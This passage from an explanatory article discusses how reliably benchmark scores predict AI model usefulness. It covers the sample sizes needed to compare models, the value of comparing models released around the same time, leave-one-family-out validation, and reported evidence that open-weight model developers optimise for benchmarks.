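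Distinguishing 54% from 50% by counting pairs would take about 800 independent pairs of systems with scores one point apart. Forty systems make only 780 pairs of any kind, and those pairs overlap. Fitting a line through all the systems needs less data, but it assumes that a one-point difference matters as much at the top of the scale as in the middle. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a small step in a benchmark score can be a large step in capability, or the reverse. Testing two close competitors directly on the outcome is therefore usually a better way to choose between them.

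The sample also needs to resemble the systems you want to compare. If it mixes old and new models, the proxy may only reflect progress over time, so Zhu recommends comparing models released at around the same time. Gevers and Daelemans left out one family of models at a time and tried to predict its results from the others. This shows whether the relationship holds for a developer whose models were not in the sample.

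A benchmark score that predicts usefulness can stop doing so once developers optimise for it. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. If so, an open-weight model would tend to be less useful than another model with the same score, and anyone relying on the score would have to check it again with new models.
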